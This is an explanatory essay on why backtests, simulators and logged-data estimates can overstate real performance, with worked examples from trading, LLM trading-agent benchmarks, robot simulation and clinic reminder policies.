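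Now take a classifier that predicts the direction of price moves correctly 55% of the time, where every move has the same size, m. The average profit per trade before costs is 0.55m − 0.45m = 0.1m. If k is the cost of opening and closing a position, the trader breaks even at an accuracy of 1/2 + k / 2m. With a spread of 2 basis points and fees of 1, k is 3:

| Size of each move | Profit before costs | Profit after costs | Accuracy needed to break even |
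|---|---|---|---|
| 10 basis points | +1 | −2 | 65% |
| 50 basis points | +5 | +2 | 53% |
| 100 basis points | +10 | +7 | 51.5% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. Short-term forecasts tend to fall in the first row, because prices rarely move far in a moment. Briola and colleagues found that ten order-book updates for Apple shares took less than a second 92% of the time.

Patient traders can avoid paying the spread by placing a limit order, an offer to trade at a stated price, and waiting for someone to accept it. But the orders that never fill tend to be the good ones. Suppose the classifier forecasts a rise and the trader offers to buy at $99.99. If the forecast is wrong and the price falls, the order always fills. If the forecast is right and the price rises, the order fills only half the time. Out of 100 orders, the 55 correct forecasts produce about 27 trades and the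 45 wrong ones produce 45, so only 38% of the trades are correct. With price moves of 10 basis points, the average trade loses about 2.4 basis points and saves only 1 by buying below the mid-price. The strategy therefore loses money, although a backtest that assumes every order fills would show a profit.

### The effect of one's own trades

A large market order uses up the shares on offer at the best price and takes the rest at worse prices. Other traders then react to it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a benchmark for trading agents built on language models, approximates this market impact as:

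Impact = daily volatility × √(order size / average daily volume)

If a share's daily volatility is 2%, an order for 0.01% of the daily volume moves the price by 2 basis points, and one for 1% of the volume moves it by 20. A strategy can therefore make money with a small account and lose it with a large one. This effect doesn't appear in past prices, because they record how the market behaved without the order.

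Some researchers build simulated markets that do react. Chen, Xu and colleagues (*Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models*, 2026) trained a model to generate artificial order books and suggest using such models to test ways of executing orders. But Linna, Baltakys and colleagues (*Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling*, 2027) point out that agreement with a simulator shows only consistency with the rules its builders put into it.

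Linna and colleagues therefore also used real events, comparing a forecasting network's predictions after different types of order with the price moves that followed. The order types ranked almost the same by effect in both (a rank correlation of 0.99). This is encouraging, but traders choose when to send orders, so some of those price moves might have happened anyway.

### Are historical backtests worth running?

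Briola and colleagues write that backtesting a strategy on historical data alone is "not possible". They say such a backtest assumes that the trader can process live data and act on it in time, that every order fills, that the orders don't affect prices, and that trading is free. In their view, relying on even some of these assumptions makes a backtest unreliable.

That is a good reason not to treat a simulated profit as a forecast of real profit, or as proof that the strategy works. It is a weaker reason to stop running backtests, because they can still rule out bad strategies. All four assumptions usually make a strategy look more profitable than it is, so one that loses money even when every order fills instantly for free will very probably lose money in practice.

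*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied several hundred trading agents that users had set up to bet on cryptocurrency prices, mostly with pretend money. The simulation filled orders at the current price with no slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price actually paid. Together, the agents lost $217,000 over seven weeks at a standard fee, and would still have lost $148,000 with no fees. These losses show that the agents weren't ready for real money, even without a more accurate simulation.

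The filter fails if the simulation also contains unknown errors that favour the strategy, such as letting it use information from the future. A strategy may then pass the filter because of the error.

### Information from the future

Governments revise economic statistics for months after first publishing them. If a backtest includes the final figure on the original release date, the model uses a number that nobody had at the time.

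Testing a strategy on today's largest companies also excludes those that went bankrupt or shrank. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that this distorts annual returns by 0.1% to 0.9%. The distortion can be much larger with a short list of successful companies. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. An equal investment in each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500.

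A backtest that matches news to prices by date can also let a strategy trade on news before it is published. A headline published at 16:05 has the same date as the 16:00 closing price, so the strategy could trade on it five minutes early. Wang used data from 2026 to test a simple rule that buys after good earnings news or a raised outlook and bets on a fall after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when news was matched to prices by date, but lost 6.7 when each headline was available only after publication and trades were made at the next market opening.

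Headlines published after the close explain the difference. Of the 444 trades, 178 were based on such headlines, and these earned an average of 103 basis points each when matched by date. The other trades must therefore have lost about 15 basis points each on average, so the whole profit came from news that traders couldn't yet have read.

Wang also describes a check for such leaks. The check replaces all prices and news after a chosen day with random values and replays the agent's recorded decisions. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information has leaked. Of the 48 leaks Wang planted, the check caught only 36 when it used fixed points in the test period, but all 48 when it used days on which the agent made a decision.

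### Language models that remember the test period

A language model can leak future information even when the data are clean, because its training data may cover the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training cut-off, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

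Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested how this affects trading results. They ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o over two periods, the middle of 2021 and the second half of 2024. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, so only the second period came after the cut-off. The market rose 13% to 14% in each period, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second than in the first, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

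The fall is what one would expect if the agents had been relying on memory, but the comparison can't show how much of it memory caused. Each period lasted only six months, too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. All five agents also traded in the same two markets, so their declines aren't five independent pieces of evidence.

Li, Zeng and colleagues also altered the news, prices and indicators given to the agents, and found that 69% to 82% of predictions stayed the same. They take this as proof of memorisation. But an agent that makes little use of its inputs, or nearly always predicts "buy", would produce the same result without having memorised anything.

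Hiding names and dates, a common remedy, doesn't reliably work. In *MemTrial* (2026), one model chose how to divide money between types of asset without seeing the dates. Before its training cut-off, it beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points a month on the paper's measure of utility, but afterwards it trailed by 0.10. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later knowledge didn't help either, while training models only on earlier text did.

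Researchers who can't retrain a model can still test for the problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures how likely the model is to recall the direction of each past move and checks whether its forecasts are more accurate where recall is more likely. If they are, memory is probably inflating the results.

A simpler safeguard is to test only on data from after the cut-off. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that a model's knowledge can effectively end months before the date its vendor reports. The vendor's date is therefore a cautious starting point for a clean test, but comparisons of results before and after that date are less clear, because the model may not have seen some of the earlier data either.

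A model's memory of the past doesn't always increase its profit. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better when Wang showed it the companies' names. Across 43 pairs of runs, the main effect of showing agents real names and dates was that they held more shares.

### Longer backtests of language-model traders

Li, Kim and colleagues built FINSABER, a backtesting system that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the market. Previous tests of language-model traders often covered a few famous companies for less than a year. One agent, FinMem, had a reported return of 62% on Tesla shares over six months. When Li, Kim and colleagues reran it on the same dates with GPT-4o, it returned 5%.

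They then used several methods to pick companies from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window. When they picked five companies at random each time, holding the shares had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent, another language-model trader, and −0.25 for FinMem. The models may well have memorized parts of those two decades, but that makes the result stronger, since it should have helped them.

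Wang's benchmark gives a similar result with newer models. It covers 91 runs of six small and mid-size models in a rising market (2026), a falling one (2022), and a crash and recovery (2020). Most of the agents' returns came from holding shares while the market moved, or from favouring certain types of share. The return left after subtracting these effects, called alpha, averaged −2.3% a year. No run had an alpha significantly different from zero.

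A single year-long run could only have detected an alpha of at least about 14% a year, so the average is more informative than the individual runs. Its 95% interval, from −4.7% to +0.1%, suggests the agents had little, if any, skill. They also earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines from their prompts.

### Live trading tests

Live tests rule out leaks because the outcomes don't exist yet when the models make their decisions. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 language models manage pretend portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days in 2025. All of them gained between 1.8% and 6.3% on US shares. The results table doesn't include the return from holding the same 15 shares, so a rising market may explain the gains. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, only four models made money and the worst lost 58%.

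Success in one market barely predicted success in the other. The models' Sharpe ratios on shares ranged from 0.6 to 2.6, but each has a standard error of about 2.2 because the test lasted only fifty days. Live prices don't solve the problem of trading costs either, since Yu and colleagues didn't model how orders would fill and assumed that the trades wouldn't affect prices.

Tests with real money include those costs. In Alpha Arena, a contest that began in October 2025, six models each traded $10,000 for 17 days. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. The other four lost between 42% and 59%. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a live currency-trading test in which results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. A few weeks with one account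 per model can't show whether Qwen is a better trader or was lucky twice.

Barton and colleagues have the largest record, from a 21-day tournament in which 3,505 users gave agents real cryptocurrency to trade. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. Each swap cost 2.3%, so a token's price had to rise by 4.8% for an agent to break even after buying and selling it. All the agents ran on the same language model and often bought the same tokens at the same time, so the 3,505 accounts amount to far fewer independent tests.

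### When a search finds the simulator's mistakes

Developers also train robots, cars and game-playing programs in simulators. They usually keep the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest simulated reward. That reward is the policy's true value plus the simulator's error for that policy, so they tend to choose a policy whose simulated reward is well above its true value.

Suppose the policies' true values and the simulator's errors are independent, normally distributed and vary equally from policy to policy. Then, on average, half of the winner's lead over the typical policy is error. Running more simulated episodes averages out luck but not this error, which is the same in every episode. A wider search can increase the error, since it reaches unusual policies that the simulator's builders never checked. The Bitcoin study's profit formula introduced this kind of error on a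 small scale by counting only the fee as the loss on a wrong trade.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) documented a clearer case in *World Models*. They trained a neural network to imitate a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs, then trained a policy inside the imitation. The policy learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. When the simulator had little randomness, the policy survived an average of 2,086 time steps of a possible 2,100. In the real game it survived 193, fewer than the 210 for random actions.

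Adding randomness to the simulation made it harder to exploit. A policy trained with this randomness scored only 918 in simulation but 1,092 in the real game. A developer who chose between the two policies by simulated score would have picked the one that was useless in the real game.

### Does simulated success predict real success?

Developers can check a simulator by testing the same policies in simulation and in the real world. Kaifeng Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for robots that handle soft objects in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*. They reconstructed real scenes from video and simulated tasks such as packing a plush toy and routing a rope. Simulated success rates correlated with real ones at above 0.9.

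A correlation that high makes a simulator useful for discarding weak policies, but it doesn't mean the simulated success rates are right. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in simulation and 10%, 15% and 20% of the time in reality, the correlation is perfect. The check also covers only the policies tested. A later policy, trained for longer in the same simulator, may exploit a mistake in it that none of the earlier ones did.

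### Estimating a return from logged decisions

Off-policy evaluation avoids simulators by using records of real decisions made under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would have done. Suppose a clinic reminds patients of appointments by letter or by phone. The old policy chose at random, with an 80% chance of a letter. The new one would send a letter 40% of the time. Each record shows only what happened after the reminder the patient received.

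Importance weighting corrects for the difference between the policies. For patient i with characteristics xᵢ, action aᵢ and reward rᵢ:

Estimated return = (1/n) × Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = P_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / P_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

An action that the new policy would take three times as often counts three times as much. With a reward of 1 for each patient who attends:

| Reminder | P_old | P_new | Weight | Attended | Weighted reward |
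|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Phone | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Letter | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 3.5 / 3, or an attendance rate of 117%. The method is right on average over many samples, but with three patients a single phone call dominates the result. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n gives 3.5 / 4, or 87.5%. This version can't exceed 100%, but it is slightly biased.

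The estimates become less reliable the more the policies differ. If the old policy had phoned only 2% of patients and the new one would phone everybody, each call would have a weight of 50 and each letter a weight of zero. Out of ten thousand records, only the 200 calls would then contribute to the estimate. If the old policy never phoned anybody, the records couldn't provide an estimate.

The problem is much worse for long chains of decisions, because the weights multiply. Suppose an old driving policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and a new one chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The weight at each step is 1.2 or 0.8, and the average of its square is 1.04. Over 100 steps, the average square is 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, so 1,000 recorded journeys carry roughly as much information as 20 journeys with the new policy. Most of the total weight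 falls on the few journeys that resemble what the new policy would do.

The method also needs the true probability of each logged decision. If receptionists had phoned the patients they thought most likely to forget, without recording why, the weights would be wrong and more data wouldn't correct them.

### What a small real trial adds

A real trial needs no weights or simulator. The clinic would learn about as much from phoning 200 randomly chosen patients as from 10,000 old records in which 2% of patients were phoned. But small trials are noisy. If a robot succeeds in half of 50 attempts, the standard error of its estimated success rate is seven percentage points.

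In trading, a small trial measures costs much more precisely than profits. Suppose the standard deviation per trade is 100 basis points for returns and 5 for slippage. After 100 trades, the average return has a standard error of 10 basis points, which is too large for the trial to detect most realistic profits. The standard error of average slippage is only 0.5 basis points. Traders can therefore use a small number of real orders to correct a backtest's assumptions about costs and fill rates, as long as those orders are about as large as the ones they plan to send later.

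Robot developers can correct simulated success rates in a similar way. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated scenes. The developers recreate 50 of those scenes with a real robot, and the policy succeeds in 60% of them. In simulation, it succeeded in 82% of those same 50 scenes. Subtracting the 22-point gap from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

The correction saves more real attempts when the simulator predicts individual attempts better. If simulated and real outcomes have a correlation of ρ across scenes, the best version of the correction needs about 1 − ρ² times as many real attempts as testing without the simulator for the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves only a quarter of the real attempts. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports savings of 20–25%.

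Small trials are least informative about rare disasters. Fifty attempts without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of nearly 6%. Simulators can run thousands of dangerous situations without risk, but they only reveal the kinds of failure that their builders or training data made possible.
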